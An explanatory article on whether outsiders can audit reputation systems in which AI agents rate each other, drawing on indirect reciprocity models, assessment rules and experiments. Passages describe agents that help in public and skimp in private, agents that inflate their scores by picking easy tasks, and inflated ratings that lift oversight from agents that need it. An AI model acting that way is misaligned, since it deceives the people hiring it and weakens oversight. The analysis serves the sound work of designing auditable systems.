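# Can outsiders audit a reputation system run by the agents it rates?

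## What would it mean to audit ratings that agents give each other?

A reputation system collects judgements about how people, firms or programs have behaved and passes them to others who must decide whom to deal with. In online marketplaces, for example, buyers rate sellers, and a company manages the accounts and can expel cheats. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, can run such a system among themselves. They trade and rate one another, and people may then rely on the ratings. Auditing the system means checking from outside whether people should rely on the ratings.

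In a hypothetical market of 100 AI agents, the agents do jobs for each other, such as translating a contract, cleaning a data set or testing code, and the agent that receives the work can rate the agent that did it. A human buyer who wants to hire one of them is an outsider to this system. She can see that agent 17 has 50 ratings, 48 of them "good", but she cannot see the jobs that were rated. All she knows about agent 17 comes from its raters, which are agents that trade with it, compete with it and may need a good rating from it next week.

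Markets of this kind are close enough to make the problem practical. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents already book travel, negotiate terms and complete purchases for people, but the parties they deal with still lack a reliable way to confirm who is on the other end. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to transact too fast for direct human oversight. They want reputation to help deter deceit by making an agent's good standing worth more to it than what it could gain by deceiving others. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) list technical components that have appeared for such markets: the payment protocol x402 in May 2025, the ERC-8004 proposal for registries of agents' identity and reputation in August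 2025, and ERC-8183 in February 2026, under which an evaluator decides whether a provider receives the money held for a job. Some designs attach privileges to the score. *AgentCity* (2026), a blueprint for an economy of agents, uses reputation assessed by other agents to set an agent's pay premium and access to work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) would let agents with high reputations work with minimal intervention, while agents with little trust would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, so a rating that is too high could remove supervision from an agent that needs it.

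### Why reputation can keep strangers honest

The standard model of help between strangers is the donation game. One agent, the donor, can give up an amount c to provide another agent, the recipient, with a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. In the market of 100 agents, suppose the recipient has already paid for a translation. The donor can spend 2 units of computing on careful work that is worth 10 to the recipient, or save the 2 units by delivering something useless. So c = 2 and b = 10, and delivering useless work counts as refusing.

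In a single game, the donor does best to refuse. When two agents meet repeatedly, each can refuse to help the other after being refused, but that threat is weak when each trade brings a new partner. Under indirect reciprocity, third parties who know how the donor behaved later help or refuse it accordingly. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) showed in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* that helping can then benefit the donor, provided agents know their partners' reputations often enough. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) briefly derived how often that is.

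Nowak compares two kinds of agent. A cooperator helps every partner except one that it knows to be a defector, and a defector never helps. Let q be the chance that an agent knows its partner's reputation, and let each agent in a meeting act once as donor and once as recipient. The agent in the left-hand column then earns, per meeting:

| | Partner is a cooperator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
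| Cooperator | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| Defector | b(1 − q) | 0 |

In a group of 99 cooperators and one defector, the cooperators earn b − c = 8 from each other. The defector gives up nothing and collects b from every partner that does not know its record, which averages b(1 − q). Cooperators do better if b − c > b(1 − q), or q > c/b, so the threshold here is 2/10, or 0.2. If agents know the records of one partner in ten, the defector earns 9, more than the cooperators' 8, but if they know half, it earns only 5. If careful work took 6 from an agent instead of 2, agents would have to know the records of more than six partners in ten for cooperators to do better.

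The condition covers only whether cooperation survives once it is established. In a market full of defectors, a lone cooperator loses 2(1 − q) per meeting and gets nothing back, so defection is stable too. The derivation also assumes that every known reputation is correct. Suppose instead that when a partner knows a defector's reputation, it is falsely good with probability e. Partners then recognise the defector with probability q(1 − e), which must exceed c/b for cooperation to survive. With q = 0.3 and e = 0.4, the product is 0.18, just under the threshold, so defecting is again the better choice. False praise can therefore undo cooperation among the agents, in addition to any effect on a human buyer.

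### Who thinks what of whom

An agent learns about a partner by dealing with it, by watching it deal with others, or through gossip, meaning a report about an absent third party. Theorists record the resulting opinions in an image matrix, which has one row for each rater and one column for each agent rated. For four agents it might look like this:

| Rater | Opinion of A | Opinion of B | Opinion of C | Opinion of D |
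|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | good | good | bad |
| B | good | – | good | bad |
| C | good | good | – | good |
| D | good | bad | good | – |

The diagonal is empty because the usual models, including the one in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024), ignore an agent's opinion of itself. Each column shows one agent's reputation. Every other agent thinks well of A, while one thinks well of D and two think badly of it. Some models assume public assessment, where all raters share one opinion of each agent, so they could not disagree about D. Under private assessment, each rater keeps its own opinion.

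Suppose A now skimps on a job for C and no other agent notices. C changes its opinion of A to "bad". Only A's column changes, because a game changes opinions only of the donor, as *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013) sets out formally. Then B hears from C about A and adopts C's view. In the gossip model that Murase and Hilbe analyse, gossip only copies one entry in a column over another in the same column. A's column had three good opinions before the job and has one now. An outsider would be wrong to count the two bad opinions as independent complaints, since A skimped once and only C saw it.

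With 100 agents, the matrix of their opinions of each other has 9,900 entries off the diagonal, and a published score reduces a whole column, which holds the opinions about one agent, to one number. A rating is also only a report of an opinion and may not match it, since a rater that thinks badly of agent 17 can still publish "good".

### What the auditor wants to know

A buyer who wants to rely on "48 of 50" needs to know whether the record is genuine, whether it matches agent 17's conduct, and what the raters mean by "good".

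A record is genuine if the named raters issued these ratings, about trades that took place, and nobody has altered, invented or removed any. Cryptography can help establish much of this. Tomašev and colleagues, in their paper on agent economies, suggest building reputations out of verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements. A marketplace signs a statement about a seller's completed trades, the seller stores it, and a future buyer checks the signature. The paper calls such a reputation "formally auditable", which is true in a narrow sense. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), the web standards body's specification for these credentials, cautions that being verifiable "does not imply the truth of claims" inside them. The buyer still has to decide whether to trust the issuer. A valid signature also doesn't show that the set is complete, because a seller that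 stores its own credentials can leave out the unflattering ones. And a signature identifies only a cryptographic key, so one owner with twenty keys can look like twenty raters.

Even a genuine record can differ from agents' conduct, because some conduct is never recorded. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, modelled a population in which public actions always affect the donor's reputation and private ones do so only occasionally. They asked when "hypocrites", which help deserving partners in public and nobody in private, do better than honest agents. Suppose again that b = 10 and c = 2, that half of all trades are public, and that one private trade in ten comes to light. Refusing to help in private saves an agent 2. One time in ten, it also gives the agent a bad reputation, which loses it 10 a round until someone sees it help again.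 Since 55% of trades are visible overall, that takes about 1.8 rounds on average. The expected loss is therefore about 1.8 (0.1 × 10 × 1.8), which is less than the 2 saved, so hypocrites do better than honest agents in this case.

Suppose an agent makes 100 trades with partners in good standing. It helps in the 50 public trades and skimps in the 50 private ones, but only 5 of the private trades come to light. Every entry in its record is authentic and accurate, yet the record shows that it helped in 50 of 55 trades, or 91%, when it helped in only half of all its trades.

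An agent can also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues point out in their paper on delegation. The ratings are accurate for the tasks it did, and they mislead a buyer only if she gives the agent something hard.

The meaning of "good" depends on the raters' assessment rule, which is how they turn an observed action into a judgement. People can judge the same action differently depending on the recipient's reputation. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Tateishi and Imada (2026) had 604 participants in Japan score donors from 0 to 100 in sixteen scenarios. Donors who refused a recipient with a good reputation scored lower than donors who refused one with a bad reputation. So an agent that a buyer expects to do the work because it is rated "good" may sometimes refuse, with its raters' approval.

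Ratings that AI agents give each other may have no fixed meaning. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) built a donation game in which the recipient sends out a number between 0 and 1 about the donor. They didn't tell their learning agent which end of the scale meant praise, so it had to work that out from how an established population responded. A buyer who finds a 0.9 in such a market would also have to work out what it means, with less evidence. Even a rating that clearly means "bad" may not show whether the agent or whoever instructed it was at fault. An agent may lose its good reputation for faithfully carrying out a malicious instruction, so Tomašev and colleagues want market audits to separate failures of execution from malicious instructions.

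### How much the outsider may see

How far an audit can get depends on access, and four levels are worth keeping apart.

Published scores alone give an outsider the least to audit. Our buyer sees "96% good", perhaps with the number of ratings behind it. That number matters because the same score can rest on a handful of interactions or on a long history. Gatta and colleagues therefore distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, the amount of evidence supporting it. But the buyer cannot tell fifty satisfied customers from one owner with fifty accounts using totals alone.

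The buyer might next see individual ratings and who gave them. This gives her something like the image matrix, as the raters chose to report it. She can see whether two agents always praise each other or whether a run of complaints followed a single incident, and she can discount raters she has reason to distrust. But the ratings are still testimony, and she has no independent account of any trade to check them against.

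A third level adds evidence to the ratings, such as the finished translation, a test result or a log of the steps taken. *AgentReputation* (2026), a design for agents that write and review software, sets out explicit verification regimes for work and ties reputation records to the context of the task. Agents may be able to provide evidence even when the work is confidential. Tomašev and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent show that it performed a computation correctly on a data set without revealing the data. They also consider chains of delegation, where A hires B and B hires C. A often cannot watch C, so B sends A a signed report, which might give a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. A then depends on B's competence as a checker, which Tomašev and colleagues suggest a trusted third party could certify. Our buyer is in A's position, because unless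 she can test the evidence herself, she is relying on whoever inside the market selected and signed it.

The strongest form of access is being able to check some interactions directly. The buyer, or an auditor working for her, picks trades and inspects the work, reruns the tests, or places an unannounced order of her own. She can then compare her findings with the ratings, which tells her something about what these raters call "good" as well as about the agent. Her findings depend heavily on which trades she may pick from. If she draws 20 at random from all 100 trades of the hypocritical agent, she should find about ten bad jobs, while its record would have led her to expect two. If she can draw only from the 55 trades that reached the record, she will find about two, and the record will look sound.

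## What does a "good" rating say about what an agent did?

Suppose the buyer can see every trade agent 17 took part in and finds that it once refused a job for agent 60. Whether the refusal lowered agent 17's rating depends on the raters' assessment rule. Under most rules that theorists have studied, it also depends on what the raters thought of agent 60 at the time.

### Four assessment rules

The table gives the donor's new rating under four rules that Murase and Hilbe compare.

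| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

The rules rate donors the same way when the recipient is good and differ only when the recipient is bad. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation. Under simple standing, a donor keeps its good reputation if it refuses to help a bad recipient, a choice theorists call a justified refusal. Stern judging, which Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named and defined in *Stern-Judging*, also rates a donor bad for helping a bad recipient. Under shunning, a donor that meets a bad recipient is rated bad whatever it does, so its rating may reflect only whom it met.

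Justified refusal is much older than the theory. In the eleventh century, a coalition of Mediterranean merchants agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. If such an agent later traded as a merchant himself, other agents could cheat him without counting as cheats. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, take the case from the economic historian Avner Greif.

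### How image scoring undermines itself

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, first modelled image scoring with a running total. Every agent starts at 0, gains a point when it helps and loses one when it refuses. An agent's strategy is a number k, and it helps only recipients whose score is at least k. In one simulation of 100 agents, each act of help gave the recipient b = 1 and took c = 0.1 from the helper. Strategies that earned more left more copies in the next generation. After 166 generations, all agents used k = 0, so they helped anyone whose score was not negative.

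When Nowak and Sigmund gave each new agent a 1 in 1,000 chance of using a random strategy instead of a copied one, cooperation did not last. While nobody had a bad score, agents that helped everyone behaved the same as discriminating agents, so they spread among them by chance. Defectors then exploited the indiscriminate helpers until discriminating agents took over again, and the cycle restarted. Nowak and Sigmund also noted that a discriminating agent lowers its own score when it refuses to help a low scorer.

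Image scoring has a serious flaw, because it gives a bad rating to an agent that refuses to help a known defector. The earlier calculation for the market of 100 agents, with b = 10 and c = 2, assumed that cooperators could refuse known defectors and keep their good rating. If agent 17 refuses a known defector under image scoring, it saves 2 but may lose 10 when it next needs help, so it would do better to help the defector.

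*Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) gives the general argument. Under image scoring, helping earns the same future reward whoever the recipient is. An agent should therefore help everyone if a good name is worth more than c, and no one if it is worth less. Helping some and refusing others can be optimal only if a good name is worth exactly c, in which case the agent is indifferent. But image scoring deters defectors only if agents refuse to help them.

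Agents might be programmed to refuse bad recipients anyway, but then bad names spread. Agent 17 refuses a defector and becomes bad, agent 23 refuses agent 17 and becomes bad too, and so on. Mistakes by raters can start such a chain without any defector. Suppose all agents help good recipients and refuse bad ones, everyone shares the same opinions, and raters get 2% of verdicts wrong. Let h be the share of agents with a good name. A donor meets a good recipient with probability h, helps, and comes out good 98% of the time. Otherwise it refuses and comes out good only by mistake, 2% of the time. The share settles where

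h = 0.98h + 0.02(1 − h),

which gives h = 1/2. Half the agents end up with a bad rating although all of them follow the same strategy and none is a defector. A "bad" rating here tells the buyer nothing about how an agent treats partners in good standing. A lower error rate only delays the result. At 2%, with all agents starting out good and each acting as donor once a round, a quarter of them are bad after 17 rounds. Shunning leads to the same half, because a donor that refuses a bad recipient comes out bad under that rule as well.

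Under simple standing or stern judging, a donor that refuses a bad recipient earns "good", so donors are rated good 98% of the time whomever they meet, and h = 0.98. Agent 17 also has a clear reason to refuse a defector, since refusing saves it 2 and keeps its good rating. *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) showed that once agents make errors, image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity, while cooperation under standing is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few agents who switch to another strategy do worse than the rest. Leimar and Hammerstein had raised doubts about image scoring in 2001. Unlike image scoring, standing and stern judging require raters to know something about the recipient as well as the donor's action.

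### What the leading eight have in common

Raters could also consider the donor's reputation before the action. With two possible reputations for the donor, two for the recipient and two actions, there are eight situations to judge, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. An agent's plan for when to help can also depend on both reputations, which gives 16 possible plans and 4,096 combinations of rule and plan. In work published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched such combinations and identified the "leading eight". When errors are rare and everyone shares the same opinions, these eight sustain almost full cooperation, and no rare alternative strategy can invade.

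Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, set out all eight. Their verdicts combine as follows:

| Donor's name before | Recipient's name | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | bad |
| bad | good | good | bad |
| good | bad | the rules differ | good |
| bad | bad | the rules differ | the rules differ |

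Five verdicts are fixed and three are open, so there are 2³ = 8 rules. Under all of them, an agent with a good rating keeps it by helping good recipients and loses it by refusing one. It may refuse a bad recipient without penalty, and an agent with a bad rating can recover by helping a good recipient. Simple standing and stern judging are among the eight, but image scoring and shunning are not, because both penalise a good agent for refusing a bad recipient.

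A "good" rating under any of these rules therefore doesn't show that the agent helped in its last trade. If 20 of the 100 agents are rated bad, an agent that follows the rules will refuse about a fifth of requests. A buyer would overestimate this agent by taking "good" to mean "does the work when asked", and underestimate it by counting the refusals in the log against it.

### Recomputing a rating from the log

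Take a log of four trades in which every agent starts out good. The table gives the donor's rating after each trade.

| Trade | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. D refuses B | D bad | D bad | D bad |
| 2. A refuses D | A bad | A good | A good |
| 3. C helps D | C good | C good | C bad |
| 4. B refuses C | B bad | B bad | B good |

A's refusal in trade 2 earns "bad" under image scoring and "good" under the other two rules. B's refusal in trade 4 earns "good" only under stern judging, because under that rule C lost its "good" rating by helping D.

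An auditor who knows that the raters use image scoring can recompute B's latest rating from trade 4 alone. Under stern judging, she also needs C's rating at the time, which depends on trade 3 and on D's rating, which depends on trade 1. Clark and colleagues object to standing rules because an agent's standing depends on its partners' behaviour, their partners' behaviour "and so on ad infinitum", and many groups cannot keep track of all this. The objection is weaker in a digital market that logs every trade, but the log's completeness still matters.

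Suppose the entry for trade 1 is missing, so D still appears to be good. Under image scoring, the ratings of A, B and C don't change. Under simple standing, A's rating flips to bad. Under stern judging, all three ratings flip: A and B become bad, and C becomes good.

The two rules differ so much because the chain of earlier trades ends at different points. Under simple standing, an agent that helped in its last trade is good whoever the recipient was, so the auditor can stop at the first trade where the donor helped. If one trade in ten is a refusal and refusals fall at random, she needs to read about 1.1 entries on average to recompute a rating. Stern judging has no such stopping point, because changing the recipient's rating always reverses the donor's. The auditor must go back to an agent whose rating she already knows, such as a newcomer that starts out good, and count the refusals along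 the way. If that agent is good, an even count means the rated agent is good and an odd count means it is bad. B's chain contains two refusals, its own and D's, so B is good.

A marketplace could shorten the auditor's work by storing the recipient's rating next to each trade. She could then check whether the raters had applied their rule consistently, but she would have to trust the stored ratings, and a false one would affect every verdict based on it. All of this also assumes that raters share a single opinion of each agent. If they disagree about C, they can disagree about B after seeing the same refusal.

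### Which rule do people use?

The auditor also has to find out which rule the raters follow, and the raters may never have written it down. Experiments with people show that it can be hard to infer such a rule from behaviour.

An early experiment by Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested eight groups of ten Swiss students. As Milinski describes in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (2016), a donor could give up 2 francs so that another student received 4. Each student was a donor once and a recipient once in each of six rounds. The donor could see every "yes" and "no" the recipient had chosen before. This record shows how often someone refused, but not whether the refusals were justified.

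*Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) reports that two earlier experiments had produced results that fit image scoring, and then tests image scoring against standing. As Tateishi and Imada describe the test, some donors saw only the recipient's past actions, while others also saw the past actions of the people the recipient had dealt with. If donors excused justified refusals, the extra information should have changed how they treated refusers. Milinski and colleagues found no difference, and suggested that standing requires people to remember too much.

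Later experiments produced mixed results. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) found the most cooperation when donors had the extra information. Ule and colleagues (2009) let donors buy it for a small fee. Among donors who helped selectively, about twice as many relied on the recipient's actions alone as used both kinds of information. Swakman and colleagues found that donors used the extra information mainly when the recipient had refused someone. They were then more willing to help if the person refused had been bad.

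Gaudeul and colleagues ran a larger test with 168 participants in groups of 12. No two people met more than once. Giving cost 5 or 10 units and brought the recipient 25. From the third of eleven periods on, each participant saw what their partner had done in the previous period, and what the person their partner faced then had done in the period before that. The table shows how often people gave to partners with each history, alongside figures Gaudeul and colleagues calculated from Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels's data, with the number of decisions in brackets.

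| Partner's last action | Bolton and others, c/b = 1/5 | Gaudeul and colleagues, c/b = 1/5 | Gaudeul and colleagues, c/b = 2/5 | Bolton and others, c/b = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a helper | 91% (162) | 86% (390) | 82% (312) | 66% (56) |
| Helped a refuser | 77% (13) | 85% (68) | 69% (80) | 50% (30) |
| Refused a helper | 50% (10) | 47% (60) | 47% (72) | 26% (35) |
| Refused a refuser | 71% (7) | 49% (70) | 40% (124) | 31% (71) |

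If people judge by standing, they should treat those who refused a refuser much better than those who refused a helper. The clearest evidence of this, 71% against 50%, rests on 17 decisions. In Gaudeul and colleagues' own data, the difference is 2 points in the expected direction at the low cost and 7 points in the opposite direction at the high cost.

In the fifth and eleventh periods, participants also stated what they would do for each of the four histories. In the eleventh, 48 of the 168 would always give, and 46 would give only to partners who had helped, as image scoring implies. Only 16 followed the standing pattern, withholding help only from those who had refused a helper. Another 19 did the opposite, withholding it only from those who had refused a refuser. Gaudeul and colleagues still consider the standing pattern important because, in their model, people can follow different rules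 but cooperation is stable only if some follow that one.

People's ratings may follow a different rule from their conduct. Participants in Tateishi and Imada's study rated donors who refused a good recipient about 16 points out of 100 lower than donors who refused a bad one. For donors who helped, the recipient's reputation made a difference of only 4 points. This pattern looks like standing. But the same participants said they were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one. The choice was hypothetical, and Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for the result. An auditor who inferred the participants' rule from their ratings would have mispredicted whom they said they would help.

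Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, created profiles on a website where members do free services for each other. The profiles differed only in their history of serving others, and members were more likely to grant requests from those with such a history. This result fits image scoring and standing equally well, since both rules give a good rating to agents that help.

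Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, extended the leading eight to games in which several agents can contribute to a common pool. In three-player games, they found 128 rules that sustain cooperation especially well. Under all of these rules, an agent should contribute when both partners are good, and a good agent should withhold its contribution when exactly one partner is bad. In the same study, language models given more information about reputations became more inclined to refuse to contribute, but did not follow the full principle. An auditor therefore can't assume that AI raters use a rule from the theory, even if that rule would serve their market best.

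### Ratings from an agent's own actions

If the marketplace can choose the rule, it could choose one whose ratings outsiders can easily recompute. Clark and colleagues study simple records, which depend only on an agent's own past actions. In the simplest version, the record counts how often the agent has defected. The record is good while the count is below a threshold K and permanently bad once it reaches K. Two agents with good records cooperate, and both agents defect in any other pairing. An auditor with a complete log of agent 17's actions can recompute its record by counting its defections, without looking up its partners' ratings.

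Simple records share the flaw of image scoring, since an agent that defects against a bad partner still adds one to its own count. Clark and colleagues show that agents may do so anyway if both sides of a trade choose at once and cooperating with a defector is costly enough. Set the payoff from mutual cooperation to 1 and from mutual defection to 0. Let g be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l the loss from cooperating with a defector. When agents live long and errors are rare, thresholds of this kind can sustain cooperation if

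g < l/(1 + l).

The donation game doesn't meet this condition. When both agents in a meeting can help each other, with b = 10 and c = 2, g and l are both c/(b − c) = 0.25, while l/(1 + l) is 0.2. An agent gives up 2 by helping, whether or not its partner helps back, so it has no extra reason to refuse a partner with a bad record. If the agents work on a joint project instead, and an agent loses more by doing the work alone, l might be 1. The right-hand side is then 0.5, and the condition holds.

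Even then, simple records limit how much agents can cooperate. In the same limit of long lives and rare errors, the share of agents with good records cannot exceed l/(1 + l). If l = 1, at most half of agents have good records, and since both partners need one to cooperate, agents cooperate in at most a quarter of meetings. If l = 2.5, the ceilings are 71% of agents and about half of meetings.

The threshold K also affects what the buyer can infer. If K is too low, errors eventually give almost every agent a bad record. If it is too high, an agent with a clean record can defect several times before anything happens to it, so the agent with the best record can cheat with the least risk.

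Recording the partner's action in the same trade as well would allow more cooperation. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020), Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky prove that records based on both players' actions can sustain any behaviour that leaves agents better off than they could guarantee for themselves, while records of only an agent's own actions support less. An auditor could still check a record of both actions without knowing anyone's earlier ratings, because each log entry would contain both. The added action helps in a joint project, but not in a one-sided job such as a prepaid translation, where only the donor has a choice.

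## What happens to the ratings when each agent judges privately?

Recomputing ratings from a log, as above, assumes public assessment. Schmid (2021) explains in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* that in models that assume this, one observer watches each interaction and passes the outcome to everyone. If the observer makes a mistake, everyone shares it. A marketplace with a single official referee would work this way. In the market of 100 agents, though, each rater may keep its own records, miss some trades and misread others. Two honest raters that apply the same rule can then disagree about agent 17.

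### How one misread job spreads

Suppose all 100 agents think well of each other and use stern judging. Agent 23 does a careful job for agent 60, but agent 17 misreads the result and concludes that agent 23 skimped. Only one of the 9,900 opinions in the image matrix is now wrong. When agent 23 later asks agent 17 for help, agent 17 refuses and expects no penalty, because it thinks agent 23 is bad. The other raters think agent 23 is good, so they all mark agent 17 as bad, even though it followed the rule throughout. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) illustrates the same sequence with three people. An outsider reading the log can't tell agent 17's mistake from laziness, since either would leave the same entry, a refusal to help an agent in good standing.

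The original disagreement can also spread to agents that had nothing to do with it. If agent 30 helps agent 23, most raters consider agent 30 good, but agent 17, which considers agent 23 bad, rates agent 30 as bad for helping it. Under simple standing, agent 17 would have rated agent 30 as good, like everyone else. The table shows how two raters who disagree about a recipient judge the donor, assuming neither makes a new mistake.

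| Rule | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | both say good | both say bad |
| Simple standing | both say good | they disagree |
| Stern judging | they disagree | they disagree |
| Shunning | they disagree | both say bad |

Stern judging is the only one of the four rules under which raters who disagree about a recipient always disagree about the donor too. Satoshi Uchida and Tatsuya Sasaki worked out the consequences in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*. They simulated 100 agents that all started with good reputations. Each rater had a 99% chance of seeing any given game and reached the wrong verdict 1% of the time. After 50 games, raters still agreed about almost every agent. After 5,000, or about 50 turns as donor for each agent, their opinions were disordered, with roughly as many good as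 bad. Uchida and Sasaki also proved that in a very large population, exactly half of all opinions end up good if raters miss or misjudge any games, however few.

This happens because donors help recipients they think are good and refuse those they think are bad. Errors aside, a rater using stern judging therefore approves of a donor exactly when the two agree about the recipient. Once opinions are random, they agree half the time.

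### How the leading eight fared

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested the leading eight, the rules that sustain almost full cooperation when assessment is public. In the main simulations, each agent had a 90% chance of learning what a donor had done and, if it did, a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. Schmid's thesis reprints the study with its detailed results.

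Hilbe and colleagues first examined the ratings with everyone's strategy fixed. They put 30 agents that followed one of the eight rules, which theorists number L1 to L8, together with 30 that always helped and 30 that always refused, and ran 2 million interactions. The table shows what percentage of the rule followers' opinions of each group were good, averaged over the second half of the run.

| Raters' rule | Good opinions of fellow followers | Good opinions of constant helpers | Good opinions of constant refusers |
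|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 88.4% | 96.7% | 7.5% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | 56.8% | 63.0% | 10.1% |
| L3 (simple standing) | 89.8% | 96.4% | 30.8% |
| L4 | 87.4% | 95.1% | 30.9% |
| L5 | 65.4% | 70.1% | 42.3% |
| L6 (stern judging) | 50.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| L7 (staying) | 86.4% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| L8 (judging) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A buyer could learn a lot from ratings under L1 or L7, and nothing under L6 or L8. Ratings under L3 and L4 are less reliable than they first appear, because nearly a third of opinions about agents that never helped anyone were good. Under L3 to L6, an agent with a bad rating gets a good one by refusing to help another badly rated agent. Agents that always refuse can therefore earn good ratings by refusing each other, which gets easier as their number grows.

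Hilbe and colleagues also analyzed mathematically what happens after a single disagreement. At the start, all agents think well of everyone, except that one agent thinks one other is bad, and nobody makes any further mistakes. Under four of the rules, the population always returns to full agreement. Under L4, L6, L7 and L8, it can split permanently into two groups that think well of their own members and badly of the other group. Recovery is certain under L2, but in a large population it can take so long that new errors occur first.

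In another set of simulations, each testing one of the eight rules, 50 agents could switch between following the rule, always helping and always refusing. They tended to copy agents that earned more and occasionally tried a strategy at random. As in the market of 100 agents, b was five times c. When the rule was L3, L4, L5 or L6, constant refusers made up more than 99% of the population on average. Followers of L8 made up half the population, but they thought everyone was bad and helped no one. Under L1 and L7, constant helpers displaced the rule's followers, constant refusers displaced the helpers, and the followers eventually returned. Followers averaged 30% of the population under L1 and 24% under L7.

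Only L2 did well, with 89%. But even when L2 was common, agents rarely cooperated more than about 65% of the time, because its followers wrongly thought badly of so many of each other. L2 could also lose to a close variant in which raters penalise a good agent for refusing to help a bad one. Although L2 lasted best, its ratings were less informative than those under L1 and L7. Raters thought well of constant helpers 53 percentage points more often than of constant refusers under L2, compared with 89 under L1 and 90 under L7.

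### What private ratings tell a buyer

Murase and Hilbe give equations for calculating such percentages under simpler rules, where h is the share of good opinions in the whole image matrix. In the version they call solitary observation, one randomly chosen agent watches each game and updates its opinion of the donor. Different raters' opinions of an agent are then statistically independent, so knowing what one rater thinks of agent 17 doesn't help predict what another thinks.

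A donor and a rater can hold four combinations of opinions about a recipient. Both think it is good with probability h², both think it is bad with probability (1 − h)², and each of the two mixed cases has probability h(1 − h). Let R(X, Y) be the chance that the rater calls the donor good when the donor thinks the recipient is X and the rater thinks it is Y. Once h has settled, it must satisfy

h = h²R(G, G) + h(1 − h)[R(G, B) + R(B, G)] + (1 − h)²R(B, B).

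Take simple standing, and suppose raters record the wrong verdict 2% of the time. A donor deserves a bad rating only if it refuses a recipient that the rater thinks is good. So R(B, G) is 0.02 and the other three values are 0.98, which gives

h = 0.98 − 0.96h(1 − h),

and the solution is h = 0.875. One opinion in eight is bad although every agent follows the rule, and most of these bad opinions come from earlier disagreements rather than from new errors.

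Two more agents now join the group, one that always helps and one that always refuses. Under simple standing, the helper deserves a good rating from every rater and gets one 98% of the time. The refuser deserves a good rating only from raters that think its recipient is bad, so its share of good ratings is 0.875 × 0.02 + 0.125 × 0.98 = 0.14. The next table shows the results for all four rules, calculated from Murase and Hilbe's equations rather than copied from their paper. In the last row, raters share one opinion of each agent, and the figures show how often that opinion is good.

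| Rule | Agent that follows the rule (h) | Constant helper | Constant refuser | Gap between helper and refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | 0.875 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Stern judging | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Shunning | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stern judging, public assessment | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The two rows for stern judging have the same rule, error rate and conduct, and differ only in whether the raters share their opinions. When they don't, the gap falls from 0.92 to zero, even though all the ratings are honest. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help the buyer, because asking 100 raters instead of ten would only show her more precisely that about half the market thinks well of the agent.

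She could at least notice that something was wrong by comparing agents. If 100 raters judge independently by stern judging, about 95% of agents will have between 40 and 60 good ratings, however they behave. Agent 17 would then have a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting 48 good ratings out of 50, so its raters must be using another rule or not judging independently. In simulations from *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022), under both image scoring and simple standing, agents differed visibly from one another in how many raters thought well of them.

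An auditor could not tell from scores near 50% which rule the raters were using. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) compared all 16 rules that depend only on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Four of them, including stern judging, leave every agent with half good ratings. Another of the four is stern judging with "good" and "bad" swapped in every verdict.

Ratings are easiest to interpret under image scoring, because raters can disagree only when one of them makes an error. But half of the ratings are still bad (h = 0.5), as under public assessment, so agents that refuse bad recipients turn down half of all requests. The buyer can't tell whether an agent with many bad ratings avoids work in general or refuses only agents with bad ratings.

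### Why independent opinions undo cooperation

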